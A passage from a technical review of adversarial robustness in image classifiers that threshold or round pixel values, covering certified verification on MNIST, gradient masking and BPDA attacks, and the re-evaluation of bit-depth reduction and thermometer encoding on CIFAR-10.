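| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% | 2^26 |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% | 2^25 |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% | 2^25 |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% | 2^25 |

Chen and colleagues describe the method as much simpler than its rivals, but the network that classifies the thresholded images was probably adversarially trained. Its clean accuracy of 98.1% matches that of their adversarially trained network with discretization added after training, and they plot the certificate alongside that network's results.

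They also estimate how the network would do on new images from the same source. For 99% confidence, they multiply the certified share by 1 − √(ln(100)/20,000), a reduction of about 1.5%, which gives 94.97% at ε = 0.1. However, Hoeffding's inequality, on which they base this step, requires subtracting 1.5 percentage points. This correction only lowers the result to 94.91% at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.3 it lowers it from 4.24% to 2.79%.

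### Not proved is different from broken

The certified share falls sharply because each exposed grey pixel along the edges of the strokes doubles the number of versions to test. At a million versions per second, an image with 23 exposed pixels, about the average at ε = 0.15, would take about 8 seconds. An image with 47, the median at ε = 0.3, would take more than four years.

The 4.31% at ε = 0.3 is therefore the share of images that Chen and colleagues could prove robust, and they skipped nearly all the others. The share of failures also fell as the budget grew, from 2.27% at ε = 0.1 to 0.02% at ε = 0.3. A larger budget cannot make an image safer, so this drop only reflects how few images they tested.

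The result is much more precise at ε = 0.1, where robust accuracy on the test set lies between 96.43% and 97.73%. With two codewords and one value per pixel, an ℓ∞ attacker can produce every version in the enumeration because the budget applies to each pixel separately, so each failure is a real error. The same failures still count at ε = 0.3, but robust accuracy there can be anywhere from 4.31% to 97.73%.

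### Solvers in place of enumeration

Enumeration tests one version at a time, while a solver can rule out many at once, but no known method is fast in every case. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for networks with two-valued inputs, weights and internal signals, deciding whether any input leads to a particular output is NP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

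Particular networks can still be easy to verify, especially if a developer trains them for it. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used networks with two-valued weights and internal signals. Each unit counts how many of its inputs agree with its weights and compares the count with a bound. Jia and Rinard wrote these comparisons as logical constraints and extended a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such constraints, to handle counts directly. Once enough inputs to a unit are known, the solver can infer the unit's output and rule out every combination that conflicts with it.

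The solver either proved robustness or found a successful attack for every MNIST test image, so the resulting robust accuracies are exact. The larger of the two networks had a robust accuracy of 91.68% at ε = 0.1 and 77.59% at ε = 0.3, and verification took about 0.11 seconds per image. PGD had left 95.47% and 87.90% of images correctly classified, so it overstated robustness by about ten points at ε = 0.3.

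The solver's speed depends on training that keeps the units' bounds small. Without this training, the solver took an average of 41 minutes per image on a sample of 40 at ε = 0.3, even with a limit of one hour. With the strongest version of the training, it took 0.005 seconds, but clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

The placement of the thresholds may also have reduced robustness. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding each pixel to a multiple of 2ε. At ε = 0.3, rounding to the nearest multiple puts the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.9, so an attacker can push white pixels below the upper one. The attacker could not have pushed them below a single cut-off at 0.5.

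A certificate can also be wrong if the program that produces it is faulty. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly reached wrong conclusions. The paper's solver for binarized networks produces a proof that a separate program can check.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST today

Chen and colleagues reported a certified result of 96.43% at ε = 0.1. The previous best they knew of was 94.18%, from a more elaborate method by Kolter and Wong that trains a network to minimise a provable upper limit on its loss under attack. Later methods of this kind, known as certified training, have overtaken enumeration.

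Most of them use interval bound propagation (IBP). The calculation starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel value x and works out, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified. The intervals are usually wider than necessary because the calculation ignores how units vary together. Training with IBP produces networks for which the intervals are narrow enough to be useful.

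In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several of these methods thoroughly and reached the highest certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 with plain IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* combines IBP with training the network to reproduce, on attacked images, the predictions that an adversarially trained teacher network makes on the clean ones.

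| Method | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.3 | Clean accuracy of the ε = 0.3 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarization and enumeration, Chen and colleagues | 96.43% | 4.31% | 98.1% |
| Binarized network and SAT solver, Jia and Rinard | 91.68% | 77.59% | 96.36% |
| Plain IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | not reported | 94.00% | 98.52% |
| IBP with a teacher, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 98.53% | 93.98% | 98.85% |

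Ding and colleagues proved 97% for binarized MNIST at ε = 0.3, but their attacker could alter only images that were already binarized, so the result does not belong in this comparison.

The teacher network also shows that a network can withstand attacks without the verifier being able to prove it robust. At ε = 0.3, it classified 93.83% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The network trained with IBP scored 94.64% under the same attacks, and the verifier certified 93.98%.

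The difference between 94.00% and 93.98% is too small to matter. Kaulen and colleagues treat gaps of up to half a percentage point as noise, since repeated training runs can vary by that much. They conclude that methods based on IBP have probably reached their limit on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They also warn that researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues got worse results on CIFAR-10 when they tuned on separate images, so published MNIST figures may also be slightly too high.

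A developer could combine IBP with a hard threshold. After thresholding at 0.5, every unexposed pixel has an exact value, so only the exposed pixels need an interval, from 0 to 1. For the median MNIST image at ε = 0.3, the calculation would start with 47 uncertain pixels instead of 784. Neither IBP paper tests this combination.

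## Testing a thresholded model whose gradients vanish

A certificate usually leaves some images undecided, so a developer also has to attack the thresholded model. The standard attack, PGD, fails because it follows the gradient, and a hard threshold has a slope of zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where the slope is undefined.

A threshold of 0.50 turns a pixel at 0.40 into 0, and would still do so if the attacker raised the pixel to 0.41 or 0.49. Software computes the gradient by multiplying the network's sensitivity to the thresholded value by the slope of the threshold. That slope is 0 here, so the gradient is 0 however sensitive the network is, and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. But raising the pixel by 0.10, a third of the change usually allowed on MNIST, changes the thresholded value to 1.

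If PGD starts from a random point within the budget, it stays there, so 20 restarts amount to 20 samples of random noise. The accuracy measured this way would probably be close to clean accuracy, far above the 74.64% that Eykholt and colleagues measured on their binarized network.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this problem shattered gradients, a form of gradient masking. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six completely and the seventh partially.

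### Supplying a gradient

The simplest remedy is the straight-through estimate, which treats the threshold as the identity function when computing gradients. For a threshold g in front of a network f, the evaluator uses

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

Suppose the network's loss rises as the example pixel's bit increases from 0. The estimate then gives the pixel a positive gradient, so PGD raises the pixel's value by 0.01 per step. The bit stays at 0 for nine steps and flips to 1 at the tenth, when the pixel reaches 0.50.

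The straight-through estimate is a special case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In BPDA, the evaluator runs the real model on the forward pass and replaces the non-differentiable step with any similar smooth function only when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both passes made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. With a threshold, this weakens the attack because it would be optimizing grey values that the real network never receives. Athalye and colleagues also note that BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

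Chen and colleagues used a softened version of rounding as their smooth function. It is a weighted average of the codewords, with more weight on those closer to the pixel. For the codewords 0 and 1, it simplifies to

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(2x − 1))),

where α sets the sharpness. At their MNIST setting of α = 10, the slope is 5 at the cut-off, 2.1 for a pixel at 0.40 and only 0.0009 for a black pixel. As α increases, the curve approaches the hard threshold and the original problem returns. At α = 1,000 the slope at 0.40 is about 10⁻⁸⁴, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

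For ℓ∞ attacks on a single cut-off, the choice between the straight-through estimate and the softened function makes no difference. Both give a positive slope, and ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes the same steps with either. The choice matters for ℓ2 attacks, which also use the gradient's size. The straight-through estimate can waste the perturbation budget on pixels that will never reach the cut-off, while the softened function gives black pixels almost no gradient, even though an ℓ2 attack has enough budget to flip some of them.

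A more basic error remains with either function. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in the bit, but a bit at 0 can only jump to 1. If the loss falls as the bit leaves 0 but is higher at 1 than at 0, BPDA moves the pixel the wrong way.

### Tests that need no gradient

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack starts from a very noisy image and restores pixels to their original values as long as the image stays misclassified.

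Gradient-free attacks can find errors that gradient-based attacks miss, but they can also be much weaker. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested an MNIST network trained against ℓ2 attacks. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a later version of the Boundary Attack left 78.5% of images correctly classified, while PGD left 0.4%. Maini and colleagues found that up to ten restarts per attack lowered accuracy by five to ten points across their models, and that gradient-free attacks benefited most.

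A transfer attack takes its gradients from a differentiable substitute, such as the imitation network of Coutinho and colleagues. Two of their attacks each fooled the substitute on about 94% of the images that the real classifier had classified correctly, but transferred at rates of 8.7% and 4.2% when the real classifier used one threshold per pixel. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect the choice of attack or substitute as much as the model's robustness.

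*RobustBlack* (2024) found that, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the gradients of robust models resembled those of other robust models more closely than those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. Someone testing an adversarially trained network behind a threshold should therefore use an adversarially trained substitute. The network itself, with the threshold removed, is an obvious candidate.

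The evaluator can also search over threshold crossings directly, as Coutinho and colleagues did with simulated annealing. Their search accepts a move that increases the correct class's normalized lead by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and falls by 0.1% per step. Because the normalized lead lies between −1 and 1, the search initially accepts even the worst possible move about 82% of the time. The search does not restore the budget used on a pixel if that pixel returns to its original level. With one threshold, the budget covers only about 36 black pixels, so the search can use most of it while accepting almost every move. A greedier search might beat the 62% success rate they reported.

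Under an ℓ∞ budget, a search needs to consider only the exposed pixels. A search that flips one pixel at a time can still miss a combination that works only when several pixels change together. Enumerating every combination of flips would find it.

### Learned thresholds hide gradients too

Gradient masking also occurs in networks designed without a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against one kind of attack at a time and tested each network on 1,000 images. The table shows their accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, whose changes across all pixels could total at most 10, and ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2.

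| Training | ℓ1, gradient attack | ℓ1, Pointwise Attack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.0% | 72.1% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| Against ℓ1 attacks | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |

The gradient attacks were stronger than the Boundary Attack on every network except the ℓ∞-trained one, whose accuracy the Boundary Attack cut to 14.0%. PGD alone would have made this network look more robust to ℓ2 attacks than the network trained against them.

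Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the threshold filters in the first layer, whose cut-offs were close to 0.3 and 0.7. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 leaves black pixels at or below 0.3 and white ones at or above 0.7. It rarely switches a filter on or off, so the loss stays smooth and PGD works as intended. An ℓ2 attack can push some black pixels well past 0.3, but the filters have zero slope at black, so the gradient is almost no help in choosing which ones. When they plotted the loss around two test images, it rose in sharp steps.

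Maini and colleagues confirmed the pattern in their own ℓ∞-trained network, which kept 61.8% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD but only 5.3% under the Pointwise Attack. They also trained networks against all three kinds of attack at once, with many settings, and nearly all kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient attacks. When the tests also included the Pointwise Attack, networks trained with one common method exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the settings. Adversarial training minimizes the loss under the attack used in training, and a network can reach a low loss by masking its gradients.

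### Signs of a faulty test

A large enough attack budget should reduce accuracy to zero. For an image binarized at 0.5, an ε just above 0.5 is enough, because the attacker can then set every bit. If the model still classifies some images correctly, the attack has missed errors that certainly exist. One possible cause is that the attack takes too few steps. For example, 40 steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.40, which cannot bring a black pixel to the threshold.

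*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this sign in classifiers that read scanned ballots. With a budget large enough to turn black into white, one iterative attack still left 16% of images correctly classified. On another version of the data, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to zero, but the iterative attacks did not. A single-step attack beating an iterative one is a separate warning sign, which Athalye and colleagues take to mean that the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local optimum.

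If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, as in the ℓ∞-trained row above, the gradients are probably misleading, because a white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do at least as well. Thermometer encoding's original evaluation showed a similar sign: transferred examples did more damage than the direct attack. The gradients are also suspect if random sampling finds errors after a gradient attack has failed.

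The expected order does not prove that a test is sound, because both attacks may be weak. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 31% to 37% for gradient attacks, 24.3% for Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores, and 18.7% for a decision-based attack. The paper presents these results as evidence of genuine robustness, and the thousands of queries needed as a further strength. Athalye and colleagues reject the second argument because a defence that only slows an attack is no more robust.

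A large gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack means that the attack is weak, the proof is loose, or both. On Jia and Rinard's binarized network, the gap came from a weak PGD attack. Chen and colleagues' gap of about 93 points at ε = 0.3 comes mostly from images they skipped during enumeration, so we can infer little about their attack from it. The skipped images are the ones to test with further attacks.

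A common check compares the computed gradient with the change in loss after a small step in a random direction, but it is unsuitable for hard thresholds. *DRIFT* (2025) uses this check with steps of Euclidean length 0.01 or less. On an MNIST image, a step of 0.01 changes a typical pixel by about 0.0004, while the grey level nearest to a cut-off of 0.5 is about 0.002 away. Almost no pixel would cross the cut-off, so the true gradient and the measured change would agree because both would be zero. The paper also reports the size of the gradient, which would reveal the problem.

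### Current practice

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) sets out a two-part test for models with a hard step in the forward pass. The evaluator first runs an adaptive form of PGD with gradients from several substitutes, then runs Square Attack on the real model, and reports the lowest accuracy. Using several substitutes makes the result less dependent on any one approximation, and Square Attack doesn't use substitutes.

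Athalye and colleagues recommend a stricter test that counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. The ℓ∞-trained network of Maini and colleagues kept 18.2% accuracy under the strongest single ℓ2 attack, but only 13.6% of images survived all the ℓ2 attacks.

Reviewers now generally expect results on AutoAttack, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls this an unwritten rule. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists the suite's four attacks, of which only Square Attack works without gradients. If an evaluator runs AutoAttack on a hard-thresholded model without adding BPDA, the other three attacks have no usable gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the testing literature, reports that no standard procedure yet covers every kind of model.

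### Hidden gradients do not rule out robustness

Gradient masking makes a gradient test unreliable, but it does not show that the defence fails. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested two defences that compress an image before classifying it. One withstood attacks that used its own gradients but failed against BPDA and black-box attacks. The other lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks.

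The gradients of MNIST models with binarized inputs vanish completely, but the models are still robust at moderate ℓ∞ budgets. The best evidence is the 96% certified by enumeration at ε = 0.1, because enumeration uses no gradients and so masking cannot inflate its result. Chen and colleagues conclude that defences that mask gradients can work on some simple data.

Whether thresholding protects a network or mostly hides its gradient can also depend on the attack's norm. In an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the threshold filters give real protection against ℓ∞ attacks, but they mostly hide the gradient from ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

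## Why coarser pixel values failed on natural images

A single cut-off reduces a colour photograph to eight colours and removes much of the detail a classifier needs. Defences for photograph classifiers therefore kept more levels per pixel. Two well-known examples, bit-depth reduction and thermometer encoding, seemed to make CIFAR-10 classifiers much more robust, but both failed once attackers took the rounding into account.

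### Bit-depth reduction

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue in *Feature Squeezing* that image formats store far more shades than recognition requires. With 8 bits for each of red, green and blue, a pixel can have about 16.8 million colours, yet people easily recognise most pictures in black and white. Xu and colleagues reasoned that surplus shades give an attacker more options, so removing them should make a classifier harder to fool.

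To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, the defence multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds the result to a whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. Three bits give eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart. A value of 0.66 becomes 4.62, then 5, and finally 5/7, or about 0.71.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They used eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet, with 100 images for each attack.

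| Bits per channel | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no reduction) | 94.84% | 2.27% | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| 5 | 94.55% | 20.55% | 69.40% | 30.56% |
| 4 | 93.11% | 44.82% | 68.00% | 52.11% |

The attacker in these tests knew the network but not that its inputs would be rounded. Even so, Xu and colleagues considered bit-depth reduction too weak to serve as a defence by itself. They proposed it as part of a detector, which classifies an image before and after rounding or smoothing and flags it if the predictions differ too much. On CIFAR-10, the best combination detected 84.5% of successful adversarial examples. Smoothing alone detected 83.6%, while 4-bit rounding alone detected 44.6%.

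An attacker who knew about the rounding did much better. He, Wei and colleagues (*Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2017) ran an optimizer against a CIFAR-10 network and checked after every step whether the image still fooled the network when reduced to 3 bits. They repeated this from several random starting points and succeeded on every image. The average perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 0.945, compared with 0.214 without rounding. Rounding made the attack harder, but a length of 0.945 spread over 3,072 values is only about 4/255 per value, half the usual ℓ∞ budget. The combined detector was not much harder to evade than bit-depth reduction alone.

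Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) reached a similar view of bit-depth reduction in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, which compares five ways of altering ImageNet photographs before classification. Reduction to 3 bits helped when the attacker was working from a different network. It was a weak defence when the attacker had the network retrained on rounded images, even if the attacker did not know about the rounding. Guo and colleagues suspected that a defence needs randomness, which rounding lacks. But Athalye and colleagues later bypassed all five transformations, including the random ones. For bit-depth reduction, they used BPDA with the identity function in place of rounding. Even the strongest of the five defences fell to 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

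### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) instead designed thermometer encoding to break the almost linear way that networks respond to their inputs. This linearity is one explanation for adversarial examples, because it lets many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

The encoding gives each pixel a row of bits, one per threshold. In this version, which has l levels, bit k is 1 if the pixel's value exceeds k/l, for k from 1 to l. With ten levels, the code for 0.66 is 1111110000. The last bit is always 0 because no pixel value exceeds 1, so only nine of the ten thresholds distinguish between pixel values.

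In an ordinary network, a unit in the first layer multiplies the pixel by a single weight, so raising the pixel by 0.1 has the same effect whether the pixel is dark or bright. After thermometer encoding, the unit has a separate weight for each bit, and for a pixel at 0.66 it adds up the first six. These weights can be positive or negative, so the unit's response to brightness can be any step function, including one that rises and then falls.

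Chen and colleagues point out that the code rounds each pixel to one of l levels and writes the result in a more elaborate form, so it contains no more information than the rounded value and has the same limits. With ten levels and ε = 8/255, an attacker can change a bit of the code for about 56% of pixel values if the values are spread evenly.

Buckman and colleagues combined the encoding with adversarial training. Because ordinary PGD cannot run on bits, they built an attack for discrete inputs, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), and used it for training and testing. They reported that accuracy under the strongest white-box attack then known rose from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST and from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, which would have been a very large advance on CIFAR-10.

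### The re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 networks with BPDA, replacing each step in the encoding with a ramp when they computed gradients. The table shows accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255).

| CIFAR-10 network | Under LS-PGA | Under the attack of Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
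| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | not applicable | 47% |

Without adversarial training, the encoded network was no more robust than an ordinary one, and its accuracy fell to 1% at just half the budget. With adversarial training, it did 17 points worse than an adversarially trained network without the encoding.

The original evaluation had already shown signs of this weakness. A transfer attack using examples made for a different, adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA lowered it only to 80%.

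Athalye and colleagues attribute the 17-point loss to training, which had made the network robust to LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, but not to a stronger one. The result therefore doesn't show that splitting pixels into levels makes adversarial training worse. Chen and colleagues, who describe BPDA as their training attack for rounded inputs, found no such loss, which supports this reading.

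### Rounding CIFAR-10 more and less coarsely

Chen and colleagues varied the number of levels per colour channel, retrained the networks on the rounded images, and attacked each retrained network with 40 steps of BPDA. They used a budget of 2/255 for ordinarily trained networks and 8/255 for adversarially trained ones, so the two columns of attack results below are not directly comparable.

| Levels per channel | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked at 2/255 | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked at 8/255 |
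|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% | 78.35% | 38.32% |
| 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% | 87.24% | 46.89% |
| 16 | 94.22% | 13.84% | 87.65% | 47.18% |
| 32 | 94.81% | 6.10% | 87.60% | 47.13% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |

Rounding pixels to two levels raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 4% to 46% at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Adversarial training without rounding gave almost the same accuracy under attack, 45.50%, at a budget of 8/255, and it kept 87% clean accuracy instead of 80%. Any attack within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so the adversarially trained network would be at least 45.50% accurate at the smaller budget. A developer who is able to use adversarial training has no reason to choose two-level rounding instead.

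Rounding added little to adversarial training. With 8 to 32 levels, accuracy under attack was up to 1.7 points higher than without rounding. Chen and colleagues attacked the unrounded network with PGD and the rounded ones with BPDA, so some or all of this gain may come from the change of attack. With two levels, accuracy under attack fell by seven points.

### Traffic signs and ImageNet

The pattern was similar for photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Under attack at 8/255, rounding pixels to eight levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 7.8% to 18.5%, but lowered its clean accuracy by two percentage points. An adversarially trained network scored 74.3% under attack without rounding and 76.7% with the best rounding, to 16 levels.

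On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues added rounding to existing networks without retraining. Rounding to eight levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 27.5% to 30.8% under a single-step attack at 1/255, but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.5% to 88.1%. An adversarially trained network's accuracy rose from 5.2% to 12.9% under a 10-step attack at 4/255, but 10 steps may be too few for BPDA, so the gain may be smaller than it appears.

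### Fitting the codewords to the data

Evenly spaced levels do not depend on which colours occur in the images. Chen and colleagues therefore also chose whole colours as codewords, using the density and k-medoids methods they had applied to greyscale images. The next table compares the density method with evenly spaced levels for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, all retrained and attacked at 2/255. Two levels per channel give 8 colours, eight give 512, and 16 give 4,096.

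| Colours | Choice of colours | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | density | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| 5 | density | 79.9% | 46.0% |
| 8 | even levels | 80.4% | 46.4% |
| 10 | density | 81.6% | 43.4% |
| 50 | density | 89.7% | 37.1% |
| 100 | density | 92.8% | 23.9% |
| 300 | density | 94.4% | 20.5% |
| 512 | even levels | 92.3% | 28.1% |
| 4,096 | even levels | 94.2% | 13.8% |

The fitted colours offered no consistent advantage. At about 94% clean accuracy, their accuracy under attack was seven points higher than that of evenly spaced levels, but at about 92.5% it was four points lower. K-medoids with 300 colours gave 17.1% accuracy under attack, slightly less than the density method. With adversarial training, 300 fitted colours gave about 47% against perturbations of 8/255, the same as plain rounding.

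The density method picks its codewords where pixels are densest, along the line of greys in the colour cube, so they represent strong colours poorly. The codewords also lie close together, since the method allowed spacings as small as 17/255 for 100 or more colours. At that spacing, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can switch almost any pixel between two neighbouring codewords from one to the other.

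Fitting the colours to the images did not reduce the need for training data either. When Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained a network on images with 50 colours, it correctly classified nearly 100% of attacked training images but no more than 50% of attacked test images. Schmidt and colleagues had already found the same gap between training and test accuracy on images that had not been rounded.

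### Coarse levels lose detail and fine levels lose protection

CIFAR-10 pixel values do not cluster, so every level added to preserve detail also helps the attacker. The results at 2/255 show this effect. The second column below is based on the assumption that values are evenly spread, and the third gives the loss compared with no rounding.

| Levels | Values an attacker can move to another level | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack |
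|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 14.6 points | 46.4% |
| 8 | 11% | 2.7 points | 28.1% |
| 16 | 24% | 0.8 points | 13.8% |
| 32 | 49% | 0.2 points | 6.1% |

No row in the table combines high clean accuracy with good protection. The conflict is sharper at 8/255, because an attacker can then move every value to a different level when there are 32 levels. The adversarially trained network still scored 47% in that setting, so its robustness there came from its training.

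The number of values an attack can change does not fully explain the difference between the datasets. With two levels, an attack can change about 48 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values (1.6%), almost the same as the 47 pixels it can flip in the median MNIST image at ε = 0.3. Yet under attack, the binarized MNIST network still correctly classified 82% of the images it got right without an attack, compared with only 58% for the two-level CIFAR-10 network.

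Flipping a similar number of values does more damage on photographs than on MNIST, even though each flip affects a smaller share of the image. The reason must therefore lie in the task or the network. Reducing photographs to two levels removes much of their detail, which probably makes the network less sure of its answers and easier to fool. Chen and colleagues put more weight on the fragility of ordinary networks, which rounding pixel values cannot fix.

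### Small changes become whole levels

Rounding can also enlarge a perturbation. With eight levels, the boundary between rounding to 3/7 (0.429) and 4/7 (0.571) is at 0.5. A pixel at 0.49 rounds to 0.429. If an attacker raises it by 8/255, or 0.031, it reaches 0.521 and rounds to 0.571. The network receives a change of 0.143, which is 4.6 times what the attacker added.

Most values do not move at all, so the question is how the two effects balance. Suppose the values are spread evenly, there are L levels, and the attacker wants to raise every value by ε. A value reaches the next level only if it starts within ε below one of the L − 1 boundaries, which is true of a share ε(L − 1). Each of these values jumps by 1/(L − 1). The average change after rounding is therefore

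ε(L − 1) × 1/(L − 1) = ε,

exactly what it was before. For eight levels and ε = 8/255, 22% of the values rise by 0.143 and the rest stay where they are. The Euclidean length of the perturbation more than doubles. The number of levels cancels out, as long as the lowest boundary is at least ε above black, which here allows up to 16 levels.

A linear classifier adds up the changes to individual pixels, so rounding gives it no protection on average when pixel values are evenly spread. But on MNIST, binarization reduces the average change at ε = 0.3 to about a fifth of its original size, because so few pixels lie near the cut-off.

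This would explain an odd result in the tests by Xu and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 network defended by 4-bit rounding classified only 29% of images correctly under an iterated gradient attack much like PGD, although the attacker had made no allowance for rounding. The attack changed values by only about 2/255, and the rounding levels are 17/255 apart, so rounding might be expected to erase nearly all of the perturbation. But by the calculation above, about 12% of the values would have jumped a full level in the direction the attacker wanted.

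Rounding worked far better against an attack that searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation. Against this attack, rounding to 4 bits restored accuracy to 84%. A perturbation that barely succeeds is probably easy to disrupt, even when rounding doesn't change its average size.

The average does not explain why, in the results of Chen and colleagues, using two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 4% to 46% at 2/255. A network that has only seen two levels cannot rely on faint differences in shade, and the attacker cannot choose which 48 or so values lie near a boundary. Either could explain the gain, as could a weakness in the attack.

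In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) measured how perturbations grow inside networks that round the signals between layers to save computation. After the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, rounding to 3 bits reduced the difference between clean and attacked signals for image perturbations up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones. Later layers amplified the difference. Under a single-step attack at 8/255, accuracy fell from 39.3% without rounding to 30.2% with 5 bits and 14.1% with 3 bits. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.7% and 92.8%.

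To fix this, they penalized weights that let a layer enlarge differences. With the strongest penalty, the 5-bit network was 51.8% accurate under attack and 95.8% accurate on clean images. The attack took a single step and was therefore weak, so this result doesn't show that the defence rivals adversarial training. Their unprotected network kept 39.3% accuracy under the same attack, whereas the ordinary network of Chen and colleagues kept 4.2% under 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit a quarter as large.

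### Why the early results looked better

The early gains had two sources of error. Xu and colleagues stated that they measured accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the rounding, so their figures cover a narrower range of attacks than robust accuracy does.

Buckman and colleagues attacked the complete defence, but gradient masking weakened their attack. An attack that avoided the masking reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding from 50% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 80% to 30% with it.

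Gradient masking is less likely to explain the results of Chen and colleagues, who used BPDA throughout. Rounding did make their ordinary networks more robust to perturbations of 2/255, but the gain was largest with so few levels that clean accuracy fell sharply, and it had nearly vanished by 32 levels.

### Thresholding learned features

If pixel values do not cluster, a network might learn features that do and threshold those instead. Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs*. A filter with weights w computes the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ of nearby pixels, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change this sum by at most ε‖w‖₁. Dividing by ‖w‖₁ gives

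z = ⟨w, x⟩ / ‖w‖₁,

which lies between −1 and 1 and which the attacker can move by at most ε. The rule for pixels then applies to features: if z is further than ε from every threshold, its thresholded value cannot change. Bakiskan and colleagues prove that thresholds halfway between clusters remove the perturbation completely if the clusters are more than 2ε apart.

A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has weights +1 and −1, so ‖w‖₁ = 2. For pixels at 0.9 and 0.2, the difference is 0.70 and z is 0.35. An attacker with ε = 0.03 lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which reduces the difference to 0.64 and z to 0.32. A threshold at 0.3 would still give the same output.

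To make the features cluster, Bakiskan and colleagues trained the network in three stages. They first penalized values of z near 0, which spread the values out. They then penalized values near the two planned thresholds, pushing z towards −1, 0 or 1. Finally, they froze the filters, replaced z with one of these three values, and trained the rest of the network on the result.

They tested the network with PGD, treating the thresholds as the identity function when computing gradients. Each attack had 100 steps and 20 restarts.

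| | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked at 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 0.1% |
| Thresholded filters | 99.1% | 70.8% | 87.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial training | 97.5% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 74.1% |

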